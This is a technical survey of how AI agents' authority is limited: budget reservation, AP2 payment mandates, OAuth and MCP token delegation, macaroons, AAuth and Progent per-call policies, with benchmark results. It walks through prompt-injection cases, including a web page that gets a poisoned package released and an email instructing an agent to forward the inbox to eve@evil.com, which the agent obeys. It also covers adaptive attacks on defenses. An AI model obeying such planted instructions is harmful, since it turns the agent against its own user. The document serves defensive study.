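The harness can prevent overspending by reserving money before each call runs. It calculates the most a call could cost from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the answer, then subtracts that amount from the balance. It must check the balance and subtract from it in a single step that no other call can interrupt. If $1 is left and each call could cost up to 40 cents, two calls can run and a third has to wait. When a call finishes, the harness returns the unused money to the balance. Since most answers are shorter than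 the maximum, some calls wait even though the balance would have covered them.

Spending can also exceed a provider's own cap. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, it can go slightly over a hard limit because the system takes time to register that a customer has reached it. A developer who needs an exact bound has to reserve budget in the harness and treat the provider's cap as a backstop.

### The harm in a single call

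Rate and spending limits cap how many queries an agent can make, how fast it can make them, and how much it can spend. Limiting speed helps safety by giving people time to notice a problem. But the limits apply equally to harmless and disastrous calls. The poisoned release needs only a few ordinary queries, which might cost less than a dollar, so any plausible budget for the library update would have allowed it.

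A limit at the model provider is also poorly suited to this purpose because it counts requests to the model, while the harm comes from what the harness does with the answers. A single request can return a script that deletes 1,000 files.

A spending cap can also cause harm. When an organization reaches its tier's monthly cap, Anthropic refuses further requests until the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit sooner. An attacker who runs up the bill can therefore shut down every agent in the organization, perhaps halfway through a task. That is still better than an unlimited bill, but a separate budget for each task would limit the damage to one chain.

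Limits on effects partly address this by capping actions with consequences outside the model, such as payments per day, releases per day or emails per hour. They work best when enforced by the service that carries out the action. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its new list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, argued for assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls on what it can do. But a cap on effects still permits the first bad release or payment, so the system also needs a permission limit.

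### Signed spending mandates

Payments are a good test of this approach because the amount, payee and date are easy to check. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In AP2, a mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay.

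AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how an agent can pay while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which state what it may buy and how it may pay. The user approves and signs them on a trusted screen that no language model controls. They name the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signature.
2. The agent chooses a purchase, and the merchant signs the exact contents and price.
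3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents them with the user's open ones.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the user's conditions before it releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant checks the purchase in the same way, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase. Both issue receipts.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires every check to run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to customers. This means an agent compromised by prompt injection can't use persuasion to get past a price check.

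AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists conditions that include a range for each payment, a set of allowed payees, a total budget, and rules for using the same mandate more than once. For example, the maintainer of the library might let an agent buy time on test machines from two named vendors, with at most $50 per purchase and $200 in total. An agent misled by a false web page could still buy $50 of useless machine time from one of those vendors, but it could not pay the attacker's own shop.

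The $50 limit on each payment is easier to enforce than the $200 limit on the total, because anyone who sees a payment can check its amount, while enforcing the total requires a record of earlier payments. FARIGATE, whose product verifies mandates, records the budget and reuse conditions but does not yet enforce them. The company holding the user's payment details is well placed to keep a running total because it must approve each payment.

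To stop an agent from approving several purchases with one open mandate, AP2 also forbids it from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But the specification makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, and that is the participant it expects to run on a language model. Unless a verifier also checks for reuse, the rule is closer to an instruction the agent is supposed to follow than to an enforced limit.

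Chained agents widen this gap because the current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If an orchestrator shared its mandate and signing key with ten sub-agents, each could make a $50 purchase that looked valid on its own. Together they would spend $500, and only a shared running total would keep them within a $200 limit.

The protocol has little record of practical use to judge it by. In July 2026 Lumar, which tracks how ready websites are for agents, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" and found no verified production use by a third party. By then Google had donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

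### What an auditor can check

Auditors can read a declared limit directly from the provider. Anthropic has an interface that returns the rate limits for an organization and its workspaces, and can show whether each workspace value was set there or inherited. Spending limits appear on the customer's billing page. At OpenAI, the auditor should also check whether "Enforce a hard limit" is turned on, because a customer can enter a monthly limit without it, and spending alerts send a notification but don't stop requests.

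An auditor can easily test whether the provider blocks requests over a limit by setting a very low limit on a spare workspace, sending prewritten requests until the provider refuses one, and keeping the refusal. The auditor needs the error message to identify the cause, because Anthropic returns error 429 for an exceeded rate limit, a sudden jump in traffic and an exhausted tier cap. A spending limit that the customer set usually produces error 400. The test shows that the provider enforces limits on that workspace. To test the harness's budget split, the auditor has to send parallel calls through the harness and check that their total stays within the budget.

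An auditor will find it much harder to establish whether the limit covers every way the operator can reach a model. If the limit applies per key, an operator with *m* keys can make *m*(*b* + *rT*) calls, so the limit does little to restrict total calls unless somebody controls how many keys the operator can obtain. Anthropic's limit applies per organization, which solves this problem within one account. But an operator might have a second account, buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service under separate billing, use another provider, or run a model on its own machines. None of this would appear in the first account's records.

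A sandbox can help by restricting the agents to one provider's address, but a proxy of the kind GitLab uses can't identify whose key a request contains, because it doesn't decrypt the traffic. A stronger design would route all requests through a gateway that holds the only key and adds it to each one. The auditor could then examine the gateway and the network rules instead of searching for every key.

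Provider records are most valuable for checking whether a limit held throughout the period. The provider keeps its billing and server records on its own machines, where the operator of the agents cannot edit them. An auditor can compare these records with the harness's logs. If the harness recorded 6,000 requests in a month and the provider billed for 9,000, the logs are missing 3,000 requests. Giving each agent its own workspace would make the comparison more precise, since the provider identifies each request's workspace. The auditor should get the records directly from the provider, because an operator could alter a copy.

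Along with these records, an auditor needs a history of the limits. Anthropic may automatically move an organization to a higher tier as its usage grows, and customers can raise or remove the spending limits they set themselves. A cap of $1,000 on the day of the audit doesn't prove that the same cap applied three months earlier. Monthly bills can show whether spending stayed below $1,000, but not whether anything would have stopped it from going higher.

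AP2's receipts offer similar evidence for payments. Merchants and payment companies hold copies of the mandates and receipts. An auditor can therefore check the signatures and confirm that each receipt matches its mandate without relying on the agent's operator. These records cover only payments made through AP2, so an auditor would also need to look for other ways the agent could pay, such as a card number saved in a browser.

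Whether these records are independent depends on who runs the agents. When a model provider runs agents on its own models, it also keeps the records of their usage, so an auditor would need another source to check them against.

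## Access tokens passed along a chain: the Model Context Protocol

Unlike a spending cap, the access token that the release agent sends to the package registry can restrict which operations the agent may request. In a chain of agents, these restrictions depend on how each agent gets its token and whether that token grants more or fewer permissions than the previous agent's.

### How OAuth issues and checks tokens

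OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user at a web service without knowing the user's password. It defines four roles, which the library update would fill as follows:

- The resource owner is the maintainer, who has the right to publish the library.
- The client is the program that wants access, in this case the harness that runs the release agent.
- The authorization server asks the maintainer to approve the client's request and issues the token.
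- The resource server is the registry, which checks the token each time the client sends a request.

The client asks for scopes, such as `publish:alpha` for a library named alpha. The maintainer logs in to the authorization server, sees the list and approves it. The client then attaches the resulting token to its requests, and the registry checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and includes the scope the operation needs. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

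A scope is a label, and the service that accepts it defines what it permits. If the registry defines a single scope, `publish`, for all of a user's libraries, the maintainer can't grant anything narrower. Scopes such as `publish:alpha` are also bad at expressing conditions like "if the tests have passed" or "once today", because those depend on facts that change after the authorization server issues the token.

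Hardt (2026) notes in *AAuth Protocol* that a policy engine can check whether an agent has the scope to book flights, but not whether $10,000 is a reasonable price for a weekend trip. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets clients describe permissions in more detail. Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth 2.0 standard, argues that the extension works within one service but not across many, because each service and its clients must agree on what the details mean.

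### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool server offers functions such as "publish a package", and a client inside the harness calls them for the agent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the rules in the revision of July 28, 2026. The tool server takes the role of OAuth's resource server. A client without a token gets one in these steps:

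1. The client calls the tool server, which refuses with error 401 and tells the client how to find its authorization server. The refusal should also list the scopes the client needs.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. Its request lists the scopes and includes a `resource` parameter, which gives the tool server's address.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server returns a one-time code.
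4. The client exchanges the code for a token. It also has to supply a secret that it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks that the authorization server issued the token for this tool server in particular.

The final check is that the token was issued for the server receiving it. Suppose the research agent connects to a malicious tool server and sends it a token. The malicious server could try that token on the tool server that publishes packages, which must reject it because it was issued for a different server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection works only if the authorization server supports the `resource` parameter. Clients must send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it, so an auditor has to look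 at the tokens themselves.

A tool server often has to call another service, such as the registry. MCP forbids the server from passing the client's token to that service. The server must use a separate token issued by the other service's authorization server.

If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the tool server should refuse with error 403 and list the scopes required. The client can then request a new token, which MCP calls step-up authorization. It asks for the new scopes along with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. If the first request was for the set *S*₀ and later refusals listed the sets *C*₁ to *Cₙ*, the client ends up asking for

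*S*₀ ∪ *C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Cₙ*.

The user can refuse to add a scope to this set, but the procedure has no step for removing one once the agent has finished with it. Some newer designs do withdraw permissions, based on what an agent has already read.

In MCP, the tool server decides which scopes each operation needs. It can base this on a call's arguments, so that publishing alpha requires `publish:alpha` and publishing beta requires `publish:beta`, or it can accept one broad scope for every tool it offers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey from April, lists the lack of a separate check for each tool among six weaknesses of authorization in MCP. The July revision allows such checks but does not require them. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the vendor Tigera, notes that the July changes strengthen how a client proves itself to a server but leave authorization of individual requests,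 delegation and audit outside the standard. A finer rule on arguments, such as which components a release may add, needs a policy check in the tool server or the harness.

### Authority over three hops

Suppose the maintainer authorizes the orchestrator, the orchestrator authorizes the release agent, and the release agent calls a tool server that publishes to the registry. The four parties might have these scopes:

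- Maintainer: *M* = {read repository, write repository, publish alpha, publish beta, delete alpha}
- Orchestrator: *O* = {read repository, write repository, publish alpha, publish beta}
- Release agent: *R* = {read repository, publish alpha}
- Tool server: *T* = {publish alpha, publish beta, publish gamma, delete alpha}

The library gamma belongs to another customer of the tool server. The effective scope after each hop is the intersection of the sets so far:

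- *M* ∩ *O* = {read repository, write repository, publish alpha, publish beta}
- *M* ∩ *O* ∩ *R* = {read repository, publish alpha}
- *M* ∩ *O* ∩ *R* ∩ *T* = {publish alpha}

Adding a party can never enlarge the intersection of permissions, a property called attenuation across hops. If an attacker takes control of the release agent and tries to delete alpha, the request fails because neither *O* nor *R* includes deletion. The drawback is that the orchestrator must have permission to publish in order to pass it on, whereas the original permission table for the library update gave it no access to the registry. To keep that separation, the maintainer would have to authorize the release agent directly.

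The intersection limits the chain only if software enforces it, and two common shortcuts skip that enforcement. In the first, each party forwards the maintainer's token unchanged. Every party then has all the permissions in *M*, including deletion, and the registry's log shows only the maintainer. MCP prohibits the tool server from forwarding the token it receives to the registry. But if an orchestrator gives its own token to a sub-agent that calls the same tool server, the server will accept it, because that server is still the token's intended recipient.

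In the second shortcut, the tool server uses one service account at the registry for all its customers. The registry then allows everything in *T*, no matter which customer asked. Unless the tool server checks each request against the scopes in the client's token, the maintainer's agent could publish gamma, a library the maintainer has no rights over. The tool server would then be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. MCP requires a separate token for the registry, but that doesn't prevent this, because the token can belong to the service account. Shared credentials are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% give agents their own identities.

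The calculation also assumes that all four parties use the same names for permissions. If the tool server has a scope called `publish:alpha` and the registry has one called `packages:write`, the literal intersection is empty even though the permissions overlap. Someone has to maintain a mapping between the names, and an error in it could widen access. Otsuka and colleagues identify the lack of a shared vocabulary as one reason attenuation is hard to enforce in practice.

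### Token exchange and the record of actors

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones and colleagues, 2020) standardized a way to get a new token for each hop. An agent sends the authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity if the server requires it. The agent also names the service it needs to call and requests scopes, and the server returns a new token for that purpose. The server can enforce attenuation by refusing any scope that the received token lacked, but the standard leaves this to the server's policy.

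The new token can record both the user and the agents acting for the user. After the orchestrator and the release agent have each exchanged a token, the result might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "maintainer",
  "aud": "https://tools.example",
  "scope": "publish:alpha",
  "act": {
    "sub": "release-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` entry identifies the current actor, and the entry inside it identifies the previous one. A tool server that logs this token records the whole chain, which it could not do by logging a forwarded token or a service account.

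The tool server can verify that the authorization server signed the token, but it has to trust that server to have copied the record of earlier actors correctly. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as informational only and doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path across successive exchanges. A June version of their proposal defines six formats for the chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose.

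### Proof of possession

Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it, whatever its list of actors contains. DPoP, a 2023 standard (RFC 9449), ties a token to a cryptographic key. The client creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the client sends a short statement signed with the private key. The resource server checks the signature, so a thief who has the token but not the private key can't use the token.

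The signed statement covers the request's method (such as GET or POST) and its address, along with the time and a unique number, but not its body. An MCP tool server normally receives all its tool calls at one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body, so the signed method and address are the same for publishing alpha as for deleting it. If a compromised gateway between the client and the tool server altered the arguments, the signature would still be valid.

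Proof of possession also identifies only the key that signed a request. If an orchestrator and its sub-agents share a harness that holds one key, a valid signature shows that the request came from that harness, but not which agent made it.

### Macaroons

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are tokens whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer.

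The issuer, which might be the registry, keeps a secret key *K*. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and a signature *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier), where *H* is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute with the key and infeasible to reverse. To add a condition, called a caveat, a holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

*sᵢ* = *H*(*sᵢ*₋₁, caveat *i*).

Suppose the orchestrator has a macaroon for all the maintainer's libraries. It adds the caveats "library is alpha", "version is 2.4.1" and "expires at 15:00", then gives the release agent the list of caveats and the last signature, *s*₃. The release agent can add more caveats in the same way. It can't remove the third one, because that would require *s*₂, which it never received and can't compute from *s*₃. When the release agent presents the macaroon, the registry starts from *K*, recomputes the signatures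 in order and checks that every caveat holds.

Attenuation is therefore built into the token, and a caveat can restrict an argument such as a version number without the issuer defining a scope for it in advance. But the registry must be able to interpret every caveat and must reject the macaroon if it can't. The orchestrator also keeps its broader macaroon, so narrowing a copy for a sub-agent doesn't limit the orchestrator.

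Token exchange is slower than narrowing a macaroon, but it leaves an auditor better records. Nobody contacts the issuer to narrow a macaroon, so there are no issuance records for the intermediate hops. The macaroon that reaches the registry lists the conditions, but not who added each one or who held the macaroon along the way.

### AAuth and other proposals for agents

AAuth is a new protocol that Hardt has proposed for agents. The revision of September 25, 2026 is an individual draft, which means that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, has not adopted it. The draft lists four implementations and describes them all as exploratory.

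In AAuth, every agent has its own key and signs every request. The user chooses a "person server", which handles the user's approvals and helps issue tokens. A sub-agent has its own key and identity, but its parent must request its tokens, and it can't have sub-agents of its own. If the user withdraws the parent's permission, the sub-agent can't get new tokens, though its existing ones may work for up to an hour.

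AAuth does not require permissions to shrink at every hop. Hardt gives the example of a flight-booking service that calls a payment processor to charge a card, which the user could never do directly. A rule that each hop's scopes must be a subset of the previous hop's would block this legitimate call. The objection is sound, so the intersection in the library example should cover only the operations the maintainer delegates, not the permissions a service needs for its own internal work.

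AAuth replaces the subset rule with a judgment by the person server, which evaluates each hop against the user's intent. Hardt lets either a person or an AI agent make that judgment. If an AI agent makes it, the limit has a failure rate, as Claude Code's classifier does, and an auditor can't verify it by comparing two sets.

AAuth also has no equivalent of the nested `act` record, which Hardt removed from the draft. He argues that the signature already identifies the caller to a service, and that the service can't evaluate parties further up the chain. The person server keeps the full chain, so an auditor would have to get it there. Its log is less reliable for actions on the agent's own machine, because the agent reports those itself and AAuth has no way to enforce the list of tools the user approved.

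Other proposals extend existing standards. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents across several types of token. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) would add a structured record of each delegation alongside the `act` entries. An IETF draft called AIMS treats an agent as a running program and has the infrastructure issue it a short-lived credential after checking properties such as its software image. In April, its security section still read "TODO Security", according to Otsuka and colleagues. They also report that the US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper on agent identity but no implementation guidance. They found no production-ready standard that could trace authority over several hops back to a person in a form that every service could verify. The drafts since then are attempts to fill that gap, but they are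 not yet standards.

### What tokens and logs tell an auditor

An auditor can find the declared limit in the token's scopes and intended recipient, and in the authorization server's record of what the user approved. A tool server also publishes a list of the scopes it supports, but the Model Context Protocol doesn't require the list to be complete. The auditor therefore needs the tool server's rules, which show what each scope permits.

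An auditor can easily test the limit by sending prewritten requests directly to the tool server. A token without the necessary scope should produce error 403, and an expired token or one issued for another server should produce error 401. A token for alpha should succeed when the argument is alpha and fail when it is beta. They should use test libraries, since a successful request publishes something.

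Finding every route to the registry is harder. Authorization is optional in MCP, and its OAuth rules don't apply to tool servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output. Those servers get their credentials from the environment, and GitLab's flows also keep some credentials there. A coding agent that can read such a credential may be able to call the registry without going through the tool server. The auditor needs a list from the registry of every credential that can publish the library, including old API keys.

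An auditor can check whether the limit held throughout the period by matching the authorization server's records against the tool server's log. The authorization server's records show when it issued each token, to which client, for which user and with which scopes. The tool server's log should show the token and arguments sent with each call. If a logged call has no matching token, or has arguments outside the token's scopes, the limit failed. The registry's log provides a further check, particularly if the agents' operator doesn't control it. Otsuka and colleagues warn that records of MCP calls are often scattered across separate tool logs, with nothing to connect a user's request to the calls that followed.

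When the records do match, they show that someone presented a token that the authorization server had issued to a particular client for a particular user. A thief could have presented a bearer token, but if the token required proof of possession, the presenter was probably a program with access to the client's key. If the authorization server also recorded each exchange, the auditor can reconstruct the chain from the maintainer to the release agent, as far as that server can be trusted.

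These checks don't show that the action served the user's purpose. The poisoned release would pass all of them, because the maintainer had approved `publish:alpha`. The authorization server made its decision before the research agent read the attacker's web page, and it had no information about the package that the coding agent would add. The tokens record who had permission to publish. To find out why the release contained the attacker's package, an investigator would have to examine the release and trace the instruction back through the agents' messages.

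## Rules checked at every tool call: Progent

Access tokens rarely restrict a call's arguments or change as a task proceeds. The harness can enforce finer rules because it receives each tool call as a function name with labeled values. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every call against rules written for the user's current task. A language model revises the rules as the agent learns more, and a separate program makes sure no revision adds permissions without approval.

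### Rules over names and arguments

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match text against a pattern. In simplified notation, a policy for the library update might contain:

```
allow   publish         when library == "alpha" and version == "2.4.1"
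allow   add_component   when name in ["parser", "logger"]
forbid  delete_release
```

When an agent calls a tool, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool before the allow rules. It blocks the call if a forbid rule matches and lets it run if an allow rule matches. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call, so a forgotten allow rule stops useful work but doesn't let an unsafe call through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same default in 1975.

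A rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a blocked call by ending the run, asking the user, or returning an error message with an instruction to try something else. The experiments used the error message. The agent can then keep trying, but Progent always makes the same decision for the same call under the same policy.

The policy above would have stopped the poisoned release, because the attacker's helper package is not on the list of components. This assumes that the coding agent can add components only through `add_component`, but an agent that can edit files can usually add them in other ways.

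### From P1 to P5

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request. In Progent, a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do what an email from alice@gmail.com says. The email's subject is "TODOs for the week". The policy then changes as follows:

| Policy | What the agent may do | Reason for the policy |
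|---|---|---|
| P1 | search for an email with that sender and subject | The user's request mentions only this email. |
| P2 | also read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages | Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. |
| P3 | the same, but send Slack messages only to `alice` | The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is `alice`. |
| P4 | the same as P3 | The agent has read 20 recent emails, one of them from an attacker. |
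| P5 | the same as P4 | Progent has blocked a call, and the task continues. |

The attacker's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent obeys and calls `send_email`. P4 has no rule for that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, which P5 allows.

The email might also fool the model that revises the policy, which could then propose a version of P4 that allows `send_email`. Progent would classify that proposal as an expansion and hold it for approval. But the change from P1 to P2 was also an expansion prompted by text in an email. Only the approver can tell the two apart, by remembering that the user asked the agent to follow only Alice's list.

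P5 restricts who receives the Slack message but not its content, so a planted email could still distort the summary. Shi and colleagues don't aim to stop attacks on text output, or attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as steering a shopping agent toward one of several suitable products.

### How the solver compares two policies

After each tool call, Progent decides whether to change the policy *P*:

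1. A language model judges whether the call could justify a change. It sees the user's request, the available tools and the call, but not the result, so text planted in the result can't affect this judgment.
2. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, *P*′.
3. A solver checks whether *P* already allows every call that *P*′ allows.
4. If it does, *P*′ takes effect immediately. If not, *P*′ has to wait for approval.

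Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that *P* allows. The update is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), including when the two sets are equal. Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

These sets are usually infinite, because an argument can be any piece of text, so a program can't compare them by listing their members. Progent instead translates each policy into a logical formula. For a given tool with arguments *v*, let Φ(*v*) mean that none of the forbid rules in *P* match and at least one allow rule does. Let Φ′(*v*) mean the same for *P*′. The update is a narrowing if, for every tool and every possible *v*,

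Φ′(*v*) ⇒ Φ(*v*).

Progent gives this problem to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether a formula about numbers, text and similar data can be true. Z3 can prove the implication by showing that it has no counterexample, which would be a set of arguments that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. For the change from P2 to P3, a counterexample would be a Slack message to `alice` that P2 blocks. None exists, because P2 allows messages to anyone, so the change is a narrowing. For the reverse change, a message to `bob` would be a counterexample, and the solver would report an expansion.

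Since only narrowings take effect automatically, successive policies satisfy

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

until someone approves an expansion, when a new sequence starts from the larger set. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. An attacker who completely controls the model's proposals still can't add a permission without approval. Macaroons have a similar property.

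The guarantee limits changes to the initial policy but doesn't ensure that the policy was right. A language model writes that policy, and the solver has no earlier one to compare it with. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest and that the attacker can't alter the agent's model or system prompt. The guarantee also depends on every action with an outside effect going through a checked call, and on the quality of the approvals.

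An organization can add a hand-written generic policy that stays fixed across tasks. Progent applies it before the task's own policy, so the model can't override the generic policy's forbid rules. If the generic policy doesn't mention a call, Progent's algorithm passes the call to the task's policy, which may allow it. The algorithm therefore doesn't support Shi and colleagues' statement that the combination never allows a call outside the generic policy. An organization that wants a firm outer limit has to forbid calls explicitly.

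### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent's tools return. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. ASB has ten scenarios and five attack templates. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which also wrote the policies. The researchers approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user.

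On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defense and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defense, which chose which tools to offer but ignored their arguments, let more attacks through on AgentDojo, and agents completed fewer tasks with it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Progent on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. With hand-written rules, no attacks on ASB succeeded.

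The researchers also compared four ways of handling changes to the policy on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Treatment of changes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | initial policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Auto-deny | narrowings apply, expansions don't | below 1.0% |
| Auto-approve | all changes apply | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | a person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

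The initial policy provides most of the protection, since it reduces successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5% without any updates. The 1.0% result comes from a setting in which monotonic confinement gives no protection, because every expansion is allowed. The benchmark figures are therefore mainly evidence that GPT-4o writes good policies, while the support for monotonic confinement comes from the proof.

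Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval, but a task can have several updates. If each task had five, each with an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, 27% of tasks would interrupt the user at least once. The manual approver in the experiment also represented someone with strong security awareness, who would refuse to let an agent send money to arbitrary recipients. Ordinary users may be less careful, as Claude Code's high approval rate suggests.

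Progent also worked with other models. The attack success rate stayed below 5% with every model tested as the policy writer. Progent cut the rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for one running on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute rates may not apply to newer agents.

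### One policy or several in a chain

Shi and colleagues also tested a chain of agents built with AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems. An orchestrator directed six sub-agents, which handled banking, travel, web browsing and other work. A single Progent policy covered all of them, because they all acted for the same user. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agents completed a similar share of their tasks with and without it.

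Developers can instead give each sub-agent its own policy. This would suit the library update, where only the release agent should publish. But Progent writes an initial policy from the user's request, and a sub-agent's request comes from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator has already accepted the false claim about the helper package, it will request that package in its message to the coding agent. The coding agent's initial policy could then allow the package without anyone approving an expansion. To avoid this, developers should derive every sub-agent's policy from the maintainer's original request, or require each one to narrow the orchestrator's policy.

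Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, argue that Progent and similar systems focus on single exchanges between an agent and a tool and don't address chains. That claim is too strong, given the AutoGen test, but Progent's rules don't take into account whose words led to a call. Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which labels agents, tools and databases and tracks how information flows among them. A rule can then block a sensitive call if information from an untrusted source led to it. In their tests, SEAgent stopped every attack, including confused-deputy attacks between agents.

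SEAgent could catch the poisoned release if someone had labeled the web as untrusted. It might also block legitimate upgrades, because the research agent learns about those from the web too. A developer could have SEAgent prompt the user for approval, but the outcome would again depend on the user reviewing the request carefully.

### Attackers who know the defense

AgentDojo and ASB use fixed attacks, while a real attacker can study a defense and adapt to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers tested adaptive attacks on twelve defenses that trained models to resist injections or tried to detect them. Earlier tests of most of these defenses had found almost no successful attacks, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them over 90% of the time. Progent's check on each call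 is harder to fool because it doesn't interpret text, so the obvious target is the model that writes the policy.

Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on that model. One planted an instruction to allow all tools, another asked the model to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used AgentVigil, an automated system that searches for effective injections. Successful attacks increased only slightly, even with automatic approval of every expansion. Narisetty and colleagues put the range at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

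Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used 24 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, eight from each of three suites, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as a routine, already authorized step.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
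| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the test was weak. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because its disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. In one suite no attack succeeded even without a defense, so only the other two suites allow a comparison. The researchers work for a security vendor and describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They did not try attacks that use only permitted calls, or attacks that an algorithm optimizes using the model's weights.

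In that test, Progent also used about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agents completed far fewer tasks. This may be because a small model writes worse policies than GPT-4o, but *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more realistic tasks, suggests a wider problem. Some of the text its agents read contains instructions that help with the task, as Alice's email did. Nearly all the defenses that looked almost perfect on older benchmarks did much worse on AgentDyn. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in AgentDyn's results, Progent sometimes assigned policies poorly and blocked legitimate actions.

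Experiments on a different defense support the idea that the policy writer is the weak point. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no adaptive attacks succeeded when the policy was fixed before the agent saw the malicious text. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios but in none of the scenarios from the other three suites.

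### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Monotonic confinement stops permissions from growing but doesn't make them shrink. In the email example, the agent can still read the user's emails after it has posted the summary, unless the model proposes narrowing the agent's permissions. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for this problem and presents PORTICO, a system for coding agents that withdraws a temporary permission when its subtask ends.

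PORTICO works from a written contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request, and what ends each temporary permission. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py` and its tests.
2. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues a handle, which is a temporary reference that works only for that file and that subtask.
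3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handle and removes it from the options the model sees.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO rejects it.

The file's name stays in the agent's conversation, but the agent can't use it without a new handle. The agent also can't end or renew a permission by claiming that a subtask has finished or restarted. PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as results of tests it ran, a signal from the workflow software, or a person's approval. In a chain, an orchestrator that runs on a language model shouldn't be able to send these signals, because an attacker who deceived it could reopen a permission.

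To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, and the other system allowed all 10. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write to a file through an old handle, PORTICO blocked all six and the other system allowed all six. The results were the same in six cases with a live model, which covered files, version control and network access.

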